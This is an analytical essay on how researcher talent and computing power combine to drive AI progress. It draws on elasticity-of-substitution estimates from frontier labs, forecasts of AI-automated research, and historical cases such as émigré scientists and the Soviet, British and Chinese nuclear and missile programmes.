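DeepSeek's record can't show how much its team's talent sped up its work, because nobody gave a weaker team the same chips and money. DeepSeek matched o1 in January 2025. A weaker team with the same resources might have done so two months later or a year later, and either is consistent with everything known about DeepSeek. Analysts also study DeepSeek because it succeeded, and they pay much less attention to Chinese teams with similar training that failed.

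On public tests of multi-step tasks, DeepSeek found V4-Pro roughly level with two models from other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1. Moonshot's founder earned his doctorate in the United States, while DeepSeek's founder, Liang, studied only in China, so where the founder trained does not seem to have mattered much. The comparison is rough, because the companies also differ in chips, money and staff, and the founder is only one member of a team.

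Chinese labs also learn from one another, which makes the effect of talent harder to measure. DeepSeek publishes its methods, and Trivium China describes its research as a playbook that other Chinese labs can use to get around the same shortage of chips. A weaker team that might have needed years to invent those methods might copy them in months, so its delay would depend heavily on what stronger teams had already published.

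## How do researchers and computing power combine to produce progress?

Economists have a formula for how researchers and equipment together produce progress, which can help show how much more a better team achieves with the same chips. Its most important number measures how easily one input can replace the other. The lower this number, the less a country gains from extra researchers and the more it loses from a shortage of them. The main attempt to estimate it for AI produced two opposite answers.

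### The idea production function

Economists call the link between research effort and new ideas an idea production function. In its simplest form:

growth rate of technology = research productivity × number of researchers

If research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers would keep technology growing at a steady percentage every year, and twice as many would double the rate. The economist Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that this doesn't fit American history, because research effort had grown enormously but economic growth had not sped up.

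Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for the same pattern in individual industries. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for decades (Moore's Law), but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. So a country may need a growing research workforce just to maintain its pace of progress.

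A more general version of the formula allows for this:

improvement in methods per year = θ × A^φ × Y^λ

A is the quality of existing methods, Y is total research effort and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. λ is at most 1 because people who work on the same problem often duplicate one another's efforts.

If research effort Y stays constant, the time needed to get from one level of A to another is proportional to 1/Y^λ, whatever the value of φ. If λ is 1, a lab with a third more research effort needs three-quarters of the time, for example 18 months instead of 24.

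### Combining two inputs

In AI, research effort depends on both people and research compute, the computing power that a lab spends on experiments. Economists often combine two inputs like these with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (aL^r + (1 − a)C^r)^(1/r)

- Y is research effort, as before.
- L is research labour.
- C is research compute.
- a is the weight on labour, between 0 and 1.
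- r, which is below 1, sets how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r).

With an elasticity of 2, a lab that minimizes its costs will use 2 percent more compute per researcher if researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute. Economists call the inputs substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. At exactly 1, where r is zero, the formula becomes Y = L^a × C^(1 − a).

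As an example, let a be 0.5 and let both inputs start at 1, so that Y is also 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1, and doubling the researchers gives:

Y = (0.5 × 2^−1 + 0.5 × 1^−1)^−1 = 1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33

The next table shows how progress changes with the number of researchers while compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity | Twice the researchers | Half | Ten times | One tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
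| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1.82 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 4.33 | 0.43 |

When researchers and compute complement each other, extra researchers soon lack the compute to run more experiments. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even an unlimited supply of researchers could at most double the rate of progress. A shortage of researchers also slows progress more than it would if chips could easily replace them. If a project takes 24 months, doubling the researchers at that elasticity saves 6 months, while halving them adds 12. Several countries have lost many of their scientists at once, and those cases provide some tests of this.

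The elasticity matters much only when the number of researchers changes a lot. With 10 percent more researchers, progress rises by about 5 percent in every row except the first. For small changes, the weight, a, matters more. If a lab spends efficiently, a is the share of its research budget that goes to people. If such a lab spends four-fifths of its budget on compute, a is 0.2, and doubling its researchers raises progress by only 11 to 17 percent at elasticities from 0.5 to 2.

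### Estimates from four AI labs

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first estimate of how well labour can replace compute at frontier labs. They wanted to know whether AI could rapidly speed up its own development without more chips, which depends on this substitution. They collected 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each observation, they estimated the lab's headcount, average wage, compute use and the price of renting compute.

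Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over this period. Whitfill and Wu measured how much labs increased compute per employee in response, and got an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, labs can easily substitute chips for people and vice versa, and doubling the researchers in the example multiplies progress by 1.47.

They then tried a second version. As frontier models grow, a useful experiment may have to grow with them, so they replaced research compute with the number of experiments a lab can run at close to frontier scale:

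number of experiments = x × research compute ÷ compute used to train models

Here x accounts for learning from smaller runs. If a run a thousandth of the size is just as informative, x is 1,000. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. The true value can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If it is zero, adding researchers doesn't help without more experiments.

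The two versions disagree because one uses the price of a calculation and the other uses the price of a frontier experiment. Labs were using more and more compute per employee. Calculations were getting cheaper, so by the first measure labs seemed to be replacing people with compute. But frontier experiments were getting more expensive. If frontier training runs grow 100-fold while the price of a calculation falls to a quarter, an experiment at that scale costs 25 times as much. A lab that spends a growing share of its budget on experiments while their price rises faster than wages probably can't do without them.

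Which version is right depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a technique works equally well in small and large models, a clever team can test it with little computing power, and the first version is closer to the truth. But some techniques can't be tested that way. For example, a very small model may be too weak to show whether a method for teaching it to reason works.

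The data are too poor to decide between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second version's estimate could therefore be badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the second version's very close fit to the data isn't evidence for it. Using another constant ratio would leave both elasticities the same, but they would change if the ratio varied over time.

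The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It drops to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 if the price of compute is calculated another way. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is just below 1, the dividing line between substitutes (above 1) and complements (below 1). Together, their estimates are consistent with almost any value from zero to above 2.

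### What people in the field expect

Some researchers have tried to get at the same number through thought experiments. In Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, three imaginary companies have the same total compute but different workforces:

| Company | Researchers and engineers | Quality | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800 | None above today's median at a frontier lab | 1 week |
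| NormalCorp | 4,000 | Like a future frontier lab | 1 year |
| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | All world-class | 50 years |

Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved, and that AutomatedCorp would progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp. He argues that anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be badly handicapped should also expect AutomatedCorp to progress much faster, unless today's labs happen to be at the exact point where extra labour stops helping.

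Greenblatt and Lifland allow for crowding by counting 50 times as many people as only about 3 times as much labour. AutomatedCorp also has 50 times as long to work. Leaving aside differences in quality, it therefore has roughly 160 times as much labour as NormalCorp, and SlowCorp has about 1/155 as much. Under the formula, if a is 0.5 and the elasticity is 1, AutomatedCorp is about 12 times faster than NormalCorp and SlowCorp about 12 times slower, close to both guesses. At an elasticity of 0.5, AutomatedCorp is less than twice as fast, while SlowCorp is nearly 80 times slower.

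Today's labs might sit near such a turning point because companies choose how much to spend on chips and staff, and they try not to pay for more of one than the other can use. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much, because the compute used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without either input becoming useless. But frontier models have also grown, so the number of frontier experiments may hardly have changed. If that number is the input that matters, the growth in compute is weak evidence about the elasticity.

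In a second set of guesses, five researchers interviewed by Forethought thought that a 900-fold increase in mental labour might make AI progress between 2 and 20 times faster, though they were very unsure. They expected gains from catching subtle bugs, stopping bad experiments early and working on improvements that don't need large experiments. If a is again 0.5 and we ignore crowding, that range corresponds to elasticities from 0.5 to about 0.93.

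So people who work on AI tend to expect an elasticity of around 1 or below. These are only intuitions, and they concern enormous increases in labour. Differences between countries are much smaller, so the choice of elasticity changes the formula's result less. For example, doubling the number of researchers raises progress by 33 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and 41 percent at 1.

The elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power can also rise over time. A lab that suddenly lost half its staff would struggle to use all its chips, but one that had always been short of people would have automated more of its work. Similarly, a lab that has been short of chips for years may have learned to manage with fewer, as DeepSeek did.

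### Why headcount is a poor measure of research labour

All these calculations assume that the researchers counted in L are interchangeable. Whitfill and Wu used total headcount, which includes sales and operations staff. This wouldn't bias the elasticity if researchers were a constant share of headcount, but headcount still doesn't measure talent. Even a perfect estimate of this kind would measure the value of having more staff, not better staff.

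Crowding is another reason L and headcount differ. To account for it, Greenblatt and Lifland in effect raise the number of people to a power of 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 people and 0.3 beyond that. Doubling the workforce then adds 62 percent to research labour in a smaller lab and 23 percent in a larger one. If the elasticity and a are both 0.5, progress rises by 24 and 10 percent respectively. They chose these powers by judgement, but any lab with several thousand researchers probably gains much less from the next thousand than it did from the first.

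Some researchers also have better research taste than others. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of when AI will reach stages such as fully automated coding, assumes that taste rises exponentially with ability. In the model, someone three standard deviations above the median, or about the best one in 700, has 3.7 times the median person's taste. A survey of 12 people was roughly consistent with this, though the forecasters put little weight on such a small sample.

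How much a country gains or loses when top researchers move depends on how researchers' contributions combine. If ability follows a bell curve and everyone's taste in choosing experiments simply adds up, the best 10 percent supply about 20 percent of the total, and the best 1 percent supply about 3 percent. Losing a few researchers would then do little damage. But senior researchers often decide what hundreds of others work on. If one person's choices directed a whole lab's experiments, replacing a median leader with someone from the top one in 700 could multiply the useful results by 3.7, with almost no change in the national headcount.

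Economists sometimes measure research effort by pay instead of headcount. Bloom and colleagues, for example, estimated the "effective" number of researchers in the US economy by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. In AI this method would produce strange results, because one superstar would count as 600 postdocs. Epoch AI estimates that annual pay ranges from around $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher to more than $30 million for a superstar.

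A smaller gap in skill can produce such a large gap in pay. If a lab spends $5 billion a year on R&D compute, as OpenAI is thought to have done in 2024, someone who makes that spending 1 percent more productive is worth $50 million a year to it. The same person would be worth far less to a lab with few chips. High pay therefore partly reflects the size of the employer's computing budget, so comparing countries by researchers' pay would overstate the talent in those with the most chips.

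Greenblatt and Lifland raise a related possibility, that a lab benefits greatly from having a few very good researchers but much less from having many. If so, a country needs enough outstanding researchers to lead its best labs, though nobody has established how many that is. Beyond that number, a larger share of the world's conference authors would add little.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

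The production function treats a discovery as equally useful to everyone, but the largest discoveries have brought bigger gains to labs with more chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al.) measured how much compute small models trained with old and new methods needed to reach the same performance, then extrapolated the trends to the much larger models of 2023.

By their reckoning, methods at that scale had become 3,360 times more efficient since 2012, compared with the 22,000 times that Ho and colleagues had estimated. The total is the product of three parts:

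352 (replacing LSTMs with Transformers) × 3.7 (a better balance of model size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

The first two grow with scale, and together they make up 88 percent of the gain, measured logarithmically. In small models, all the methods Gundlach's team tested produced a combined gain of only 7.9 times, less than half of what multiplying their separate effects would predict. A country with many researchers who each find a small improvement may therefore gain less than their individual results suggest.

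The growth with scale comes from the slopes of two curves. In both kinds of network, the error that more training can remove falls as a power of compute, C. The power is −0.093 for Transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. The number of times more compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer therefore grows as:

C^(0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

Each tenfold increase in compute makes the Transformer's efficiency advantage about 2.4 times larger. A lab with a hundredth of the leader's compute therefore gets about a sixth of the leader's efficiency gain from the same discovery. Even if the smaller lab makes the discovery, the leader benefits more once it learns the method.

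A shortage of chips also makes such discoveries harder to find, because an idea that transforms large models may help small ones only a little, or even make them worse. For example, in 2020 talented researchers published a rule for balancing model size and data that gave too little weight to data, partly because they had worked with small models. Other researchers corrected it in 2022.

This is evidence that talent and chips are complements, at least for the most important discoveries. It also supports the version of Whitfill and Wu's model that counts frontier experiments. If that version is right, limits on computing power, including regulatory limits, would slow the discovery of new methods as well as the training of new models.

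Talented researchers with few chips can still find improvements that work at every scale. One is mixture of experts, a design DeepSeek refined, which roughly halves the compute needed regardless of scale. But Gundlach's team found that all improvements of this kind together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten over the whole period.

The exact figures are uncertain because the largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the results are extrapolated across a more than 100,000-fold increase in compute. Changing the gap between the two slopes by up to a quarter in either direction gives a total gain between 485 and 35,860, compared with the original estimate of 3,360, though the scale-dependent methods account for most of the gain in every case. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, which R1 relied on, so it can't show whether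 more recent discoveries depend on scale to the same extent.

### When AI does part of the research

AI systems that can do research add to L. Whitfill and Wu describe the extreme case, in which an AI can do everything a human researcher can:

L = H + (A × K ÷ c)

H is the number of human researchers, K is the compute a lab uses to run AI researchers, and c is the compute each AI researcher would need if A, the quality of methods, were 1. Better methods raise A, so the same chips can run more AI researchers. Labour then depends on chips as well as people, and chips running AI researchers can't be used for experiments.

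Measured gains so far are smaller and hard to interpret. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, compares two sets of researchers' estimates of their own productivity. The estimates in Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview suggest that AI made staff about four times as productive, while those in a METR study suggest a figure of about two times. Both reports urge great caution.

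Anthropic also reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code to its products and systems as before, but their research may not have sped up as much. If coding took half of a researcher's time and became eight times faster while nothing else changed, the whole job would go only 1.8 times faster. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in code still implies that each researcher became more than twice as productive.

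Compute then limits the effect on progress. If research labour really has quadrupled and a is 0.5, progress is 1.6 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.5, 2 times as fast at 1 and 2.25 times as fast at 2.

Research tasks that AI can't do may hold back the rest of the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists a shortage of human labour as a possible bottleneck, because AI agents may help with only some parts of the research process. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do. In this model, better technology gets more AI research out of each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that need a human.

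The second effect determines how long human researchers remain a bottleneck. Suppose people must still do a fifth of the work and AI does the rest almost instantly. Research can then go at most five times faster, and its speed depends on how quickly people finish their part. If their share falls to a fiftieth, a country needs only a tenth as many researchers to do the same amount of research as before.

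### Does human talent then matter less or more?

The argument that a lead in human researchers would matter less once AI can do research rests on arithmetic. If one country has 10,000 researchers and another has 5,000 equally good ones, the first has twice as much research labour. If each country also runs 100,000 AI researchers as capable as its people, the totals are 110,000 and 105,000, and the first country's advantage shrinks to about 5 percent. Chips would matter more, because they would run the experiments and also supply most of the labour.

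The opposite case rests on research taste, which works like extra compute. When AI makes ordinary research labour plentiful, experiments become the bottleneck, and choosing them well becomes more valuable. The formula can show this too, with a at 0.5 and an elasticity of 0.5:

| Research labour | Progress with ordinary judgement | Progress if each experiment is twice as informative | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
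| 1 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 3.92 | 98% |

Better judgement adds only a third to progress with the original amount of labour, but nearly doubles it with 100 times as much. A country whose researchers chose experiments better than any others, human or AI, would therefore gain more from their talent after AI took over the routine work.

The disagreement is mainly about how soon AI will match the judgement of the best researchers. In the Mythos Preview report, 4 of 18 people surveyed thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of work on the tools around it. Replacing the people who decide what a lab should work on would be harder, but models improve quickly.

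Anthropic's TASTE test measures research judgement by having models pick the better of two research proposals and comparing their choices with those of human researchers. Where a second researcher had scored both proposals, the two researchers agreed 83 percent of the time. That figure is based on only 50 pairs, so its margin of error is about 10 points, but it is well above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Researchers evidently share some sense of what makes a good proposal, which an AI might learn. But they can agree and be wrong, and a model that matched the typical researcher could still fall short of the best.

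Both cases could be right at different times. A lead in human talent would matter most while AI can run experiments but can't choose them as well as the best researchers do. Once AI can choose them that well, a country with enough chips could make up for most of its shortage of researchers.

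## What happened when scientists moved between countries in the past?

Purges, wars and the collapse of states forced many scientists to move in the twentieth century. Because these moves had little to do with equipment or pay, they are the nearest thing to an experiment on the value of talent. University departments that lost scientists produced less for decades, and some fields that gained them produced more. But most of the studies count papers or patents, and only the history of weapons programmes gives much evidence about when countries reached a technology. In the best-documented case, the Soviet atomic bomb, stolen knowledge probably saved one to two years.

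### Losing scientists and losing buildings

In April 1933, the Nazi government ordered civil servants "not of Aryan descent" to retire. German professors were civil servants, so universities had to dismiss their Jewish scientists, however eminent. About a decade later, Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) used the two events to compare the effects of losing scientists with those of losing facilities.

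The dismissals hit departments very unevenly, because some had employed many Jewish scientists and others none. Bombs also wrecked some science buildings and spared others. Neither loss depended on how well a department's research was going, so German and Austrian departments that lost little can serve as a comparison group for those that lost a lot.

Losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output varied) in the short run, and the loss persisted in the long run. Losing star scientists did the most harm. Losing 10 percent of its buildings lowered a department's output by 0.05 standard deviations, but only temporarily.

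The comparison resembles the one between researchers and research compute. In the production function, small losses of people and of equipment reduce output in the ratio of a, the weight on labour, to 1 − a. If buildings stand for all equipment, Waldinger's results imply:

a ÷ (1 − a) = 0.2 ÷ 0.05 = 4, so a = 0.8

People mattered more than buildings in German science, but that doesn't mean they matter more than chips in AI. If an AI lab spends four-fifths of its budget on compute and the rest on researchers, and spends it efficiently, losing a tenth of its chips would hurt it four times as much as losing a tenth of its researchers.

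The effect of losing buildings is also a poor guide to the effect of lacking chips. A mathematician can work in a borrowed room, and a chemist may rescue instruments from a damaged laboratory, but nobody can run a large training experiment without the hardware. Germany could also rebuild after the war, and the damage to its bombed departments faded. A country under export controls may be unable to replace missing chips for years, so it can't count on a similar recovery.

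The losses lasted partly because good scientists attract others. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) summarises Waldinger's related work, which attributes the long decline to weaker appointments in later years. The remaining professors did not become less productive when their colleagues left, but doctoral students in the affected departments did worse. A 1935 survey of working researchers would have shown the departures but not the weaker generation that followed.

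*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) used deaths as another test of how losing an eminent scientist affects collaborators. It compared the collaborators of 112 eminent academics who died early and unexpectedly with similar scientists whose eminent co-authors had lived. The quality-adjusted output of those who lost a collaborator fell by 5 to 8 percent and stayed lower. This estimate excludes the papers the dead scientists would have written.

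Azoulay and colleagues found that when a star scientist died, how much a collaborator's output fell depended more on whether the two worked on the same ideas than on whether they worked in the same place or knew each other well. If the same holds when a scientist emigrates, others will keep much of the benefit as long as they can still follow the scientist's work, which they can't do if the scientist joins a secret project.

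The death of a leading scientist can also help a field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, found that after a star scientist died, people who had never worked with the star published 8.6 percent more articles in the field on average. Many of these people were new to the field, and their articles were unusually likely to be highly cited. Eminent scientists had apparently kept some outsiders away. The 5 to 8 percent loss therefore overstates the harm to the field as a whole, though a country gains from the newcomers only if it employs them or can learn from what they publish.

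### What the receiving countries gained

Of the 535 chemists who taught at German and Austrian universities, 93 lost their posts between 1933 and 1941. Moser and colleagues traced 26 who went on to work in the United States and 26 who went to Britain. To measure the émigrés' effect on American chemistry, they compared US patents from 1920 to 1970 in 60 fields where the émigrés had patents with those in 106 fields where only other German chemists did.

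After 1933, American inventors' patents rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields relative to other fields. The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway, so Moser and colleagues also estimated the effect using the fields in which all the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when none of them could have been planning an American career. This raised the estimate to 71 percent. They think the first estimate was too low because the US did not get the most promising people or let them work wherever they wanted. Britain was the first choice of many, and antisemitic employers shut émigrés out of some of the best jobs. The chemical company Du Pont turned down Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish.

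The extra patents came mostly from people new to these fields. Established American inventors did not become more productive. Most of the new inventors had never patented in any of the 166 fields, so the émigrés seem to have increased the number of inventors in American chemistry instead of just moving existing ones between fields.

However, a 31 percent increase looks too large for 26 people to have caused. The data contain about 1.37 million patents, or roughly 160 per field per year. If the émigrés' fields were of average size, a 31 percent increase would mean 2,000 to 3,000 extra patents a year, or about 100 for each émigré. Moser and colleagues note that the professors were a small part of a much larger migration, and that younger German chemists worked in the same fields. They also report that the estimate falls most when they account for each field's growth before 1933. Some of the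 increase was probably due to other refugees, and some to growth that had already begun.

Borjas and Doran identified 1,051 Soviet mathematicians who emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, 336 of them to the United States (*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*). Between 1992 and 2008, the average émigré in the US published 20 more papers than the average American mathematician.

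Decades of isolation had led the two countries to specialise in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. Borjas and Doran could therefore compare Americans who worked on Soviet specialities with Americans who did not. For someone whose earlier work matched the Soviet pattern perfectly, the model predicts 0.13 fewer papers a year than for someone whose work was unrelated to it:

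0.13 × 17 years = 2.2 papers

The average American published 6.8 papers in those 17 years, so the loss is about a third. Few people had such a large overlap, and most lost much less. But the quarter of mathematicians whose work was closest to the Soviet pattern also produced roughly 15 to 20 percent fewer highly cited papers than before. Those who wrote papers with an émigré did not have this decline, perhaps because the émigrés helped them or chose strong partners.

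The total output of American mathematics hardly changed. Based on their earlier careers, the Americans were expected to publish 9,482 papers a year between 1992 and 1999. They published 8,875, and the émigrés added 371, which made up most of the shortfall. Over the longer period to 2008, the combined total was 284 papers a year above the prediction, which isn't statistically significant. But the margin of error is about 330 papers, so all of the émigrés' 433 papers a year could have been a net addition. The evidence that newcomers displaced Americans is good for the 1990s but inconclusive for the longer period.

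Borjas and Doran attribute the displacement to a shortage of jobs and journal space. Doctoral mathematics departments had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later, so there were few new posts for the arrivals. Harvard asked 54 foundations for money to help absorb Soviet mathematicians, and all refused. Chemistry in the 1930s and 1940s had more room to grow, because companies could hire more inventors and there is no limit on the number of patents. The two studies also cover different groups, since Moser and colleagues counted everyone in a field, including those who entered after the émigrés arrived, while Borjas and Doran followed people who were already there. Even so, the contrast suggests that new talent adds the most when other resources can grow with it.

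The Soviet émigrés also brought knowledge that Americans could have read but mostly hadn't. English translations of Soviet journals had existed since 1949. In January 1962, NASA announced the discovery of a radiation belt that Soviet rockets had found in 1959 and translated journals had already described. After 1990, the share of American mathematicians' citations that went to Soviet work roughly tripled, and even papers from before the collapse gained attention, evidently because Americans learned through personal contact what was worth reading. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years, asked the visiting Soviet mathematician Nicolai Reshetikhin for help and found that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on such problems.

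*Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaulé, 2020) examines whether equally talented people achieve more in some countries than in others. It uses scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, to measure early talent. Each extra point, out of 42, was associated with 2.6 percent more mathematics papers later in life. Among contestants with the same score, those from low-income countries published 34 percent fewer papers and received 56 percent fewer citations than those from high-income countries.

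Much of that gap arose because talented people from poorer countries were less likely to become mathematicians. Agarwal and Gaulé compared countries of origin and did not assign anyone to move, so their figures don't show how much a given person would gain from emigrating. The figures are less relevant to surveys of AI authors, who have already become researchers. But they suggest that a country can raise its output without attracting anyone from abroad, by making research careers possible for more of its own best students. China's increase in home-trained researchers would fit that pattern.

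### How long it took other countries to build the bomb

Unlike patent counts, nuclear programmes can show whether a country reached a capability sooner, because the first successful test marks a clear endpoint. The starting dates below are the ones usually given for a full-scale effort, though historians could defend others.

| Country | Full-scale effort began | First test | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
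| United States | Mid-1942 | July 1945 | 3 years |
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years |
| United Kingdom | January 1947 | October 1952 | Almost 6 years |
| China | January 1955 | October 1964 | Almost 10 years |

The three countries that followed the United States all took longer to build a bomb, even though they knew it was possible. The United States had advantages unrelated to talent, including the world's largest economy and a wartime budget, but it also had many of the best scientists. Moser and colleagues name Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner, Edward Teller, John von Neumann and Hans Bethe among the émigrés at the core of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. Nobody has measured how many months these émigrés saved, and patents can't be used to estimate it because the project's work was secret.

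The Soviet programme allows a better estimate, because historians know roughly what it received from outside. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium design, and the first Soviet bomb copied it. *Stalin and the Bomb* (Holloway, 1994) estimates that espionage saved about one to two years. By that estimate, spying cut the Soviet effort from five or six years to four, a reduction of between a fifth and a third.

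The Soviet Union tested its own design in September 1951, two years after testing its copy of the American bomb, which provides a check on this estimate. The new bomb was lighter and more powerful. Work on the copy may have delayed it, but Soviet designers also learned from that work, so the date is only a rough guide to when they would have succeeded alone.

Holloway thought the German specialists whom the Soviet Union recruited after the war contributed little to its atomic bomb. The main exception was Nikolaus Riehl, whose group helped Soviet factories produce pure uranium metal. Others worked on separating uranium isotopes, which the first Soviet bomb did not need because it used plutonium. The recruits were capable, but most did not work on the step that was holding up the first test.

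That step was producing enough nuclear material. At the end of the war, Soviet teams found about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany, and Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the programme, later said it had saved about a year. The first large Soviet reactor started up in June 1948, and there wasn't enough plutonium for a bomb until the summer of 1949. Better bomb designers could therefore have done little to bring the test forward. Designs and uranium each saved about a year or more, but the two savings can't simply be added together, because a finished design can't be used until the material is ready.

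Britain had an advantage over the Soviet Union because some two dozen scientists from its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos. One of them, William Penney, led the design of the British bomb. Even so, Britain needed almost six years to build it after the US ended most nuclear cooperation in 1946.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that such delays are partly due to tacit knowledge. The American weapons designers they interviewed said they relied on judgement developed over years of working with experienced colleagues. Computer simulations did not provide all the information they needed, so they had to judge which departures from a tested design were safe. The paper concludes that if countries stopped designing nuclear weapons for long enough, this skill would disappear and they would have to reinvent part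 of the technology.

The interviews are good evidence that the skill exists, but the length of the programmes is weaker evidence that a lack of it caused the delays. Britain had to build reactors and a plutonium plant while recovering from the war, and that work would have taken years even if every British designer had come from Los Alamos. The designers were also describing the skill needed for advanced modern weapons, which are much harder to get right than a first crude bomb.

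Later nuclear weapons projects took longer than earlier ones, even though more of the basic science was public and industrial equipment had improved. Hymans (2012), in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, found that countries that began dedicated projects before 1970 took about seven years on average. Most later projects failed, and the few that succeeded took about 17 years.

Hymans blames poor management for the slowdown. In states with weak institutions, leaders interfered in technical work, set impossible deadlines and rewarded loyalty over competence, and scientists lost the professional independence they needed. Iraq spent heavily on a bomb for years without completing one. China's leaders gave their nuclear scientists some protection from political campaigns. Export controls and diplomatic pressure also became stronger after 1970 and must explain some of the slowdown. But if Hymans is even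 partly right, the number of scientists is a poor predictor of a country's speed unless their employers let them work without interference.

### Qian Xuesen and China's missiles

People who want the United States to keep its foreign scientists often cite Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerodynamicist. He came to the US in 1935, became a leading rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology and helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1950 the US government accused him of having been a communist and withdrew his security clearance. It kept him in the country until 1955 so that his secret knowledge would go out of date, then deported him. Dan Kimball, a senior navy official who had said Qian was worth several army divisions, later called the deportation the stupidest thing the country had ever done.

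Qian soon became the scientific head of China's missile programme. In 1956 he proposed a plan for the industry and took charge of its new research academy, where few staff had ever seen a missile. China launched its first ballistic missile in November 1960 and its first successful missile of its own design in June 1964. In October 1966 it fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead.

The argument that Qian had a large effect rests on his experience. Hardly anyone else in China had worked on rockets at that level, and he could train engineers, choose between designs and persuade political leaders to pay for them. Iris Chang's biography, *Thread of the Silkworm* (1995), presents him chiefly as an organiser and scientific leader rather than as the inventor of particular missiles. If that is right, his influence was like that of a research director whose choices guide hundreds of people.

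China also had help besides Qian. The missile that flew in 1960 was a copy of the Soviet R-2, and the Soviet Union had supplied examples, drawings and advisers before withdrawing its specialists that summer. China's leaders had also made missiles a national priority and would have put someone else in charge if Qian had not been there. Many other scientists had returned from abroad. Of the 23 people China honoured in 1999 for their work on its nuclear weapons, missiles and satellites, 21 had studied or worked in other countries.

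China's nuclear programme offers a rough comparison. Like the missile programme, it began with Soviet help, lost that help around 1960 and relied on scientists with foreign training, but Qian did not lead it. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, only four months after its own missile design first succeeded. If Qian had sped up the missile programme by several years, we might expect missiles to have come well before the bomb. The two technologies differ too much for this to settle the matter, and the missile programme might have fallen far behind without him. Estimates of the time he saved therefore range from very little to many years, and no second case exists that could narrow them.

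### From chemists and bombs to AI

The effects on patents and papers do not convert easily into dates. Suppose that patents measured progress perfectly, and that a chemical process would have taken American inventors 36 months to develop. A 31 percent faster pace would cut this to 27 or 28 months:

36 ÷ 1.31 ≈ 27.5

The gain came late and gradually. American inventors who worked directly with the émigré professors became active in the émigrés' fields mainly after 1940, seven years after the first dismissals. NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014) describes patenting as still elevated in the 1950s. A country in a three-year race would have seen almost none of this benefit. A newcomer's own contributions would arrive sooner, especially if he brought a finished method, as Fuchs in effect did for the Soviet Union.

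AI methods usually spread much faster than those of chemistry or Soviet mathematics did. Because so much AI research is public, a researcher who moves brings less knowledge that is new to the destination country. DeepSeek needed only about four months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. When others can copy that quickly, keeping or losing one inventor can't change the followers' lag by years unless the invention stays secret. The bomb programmes are a better comparison for unpublished methods at frontier labs. But AI developers can test an idea in days or weeks, while a plutonium plant takes years to build, so a single stolen AI method would probably save less than the one to two years that espionage saved the Soviet Union.

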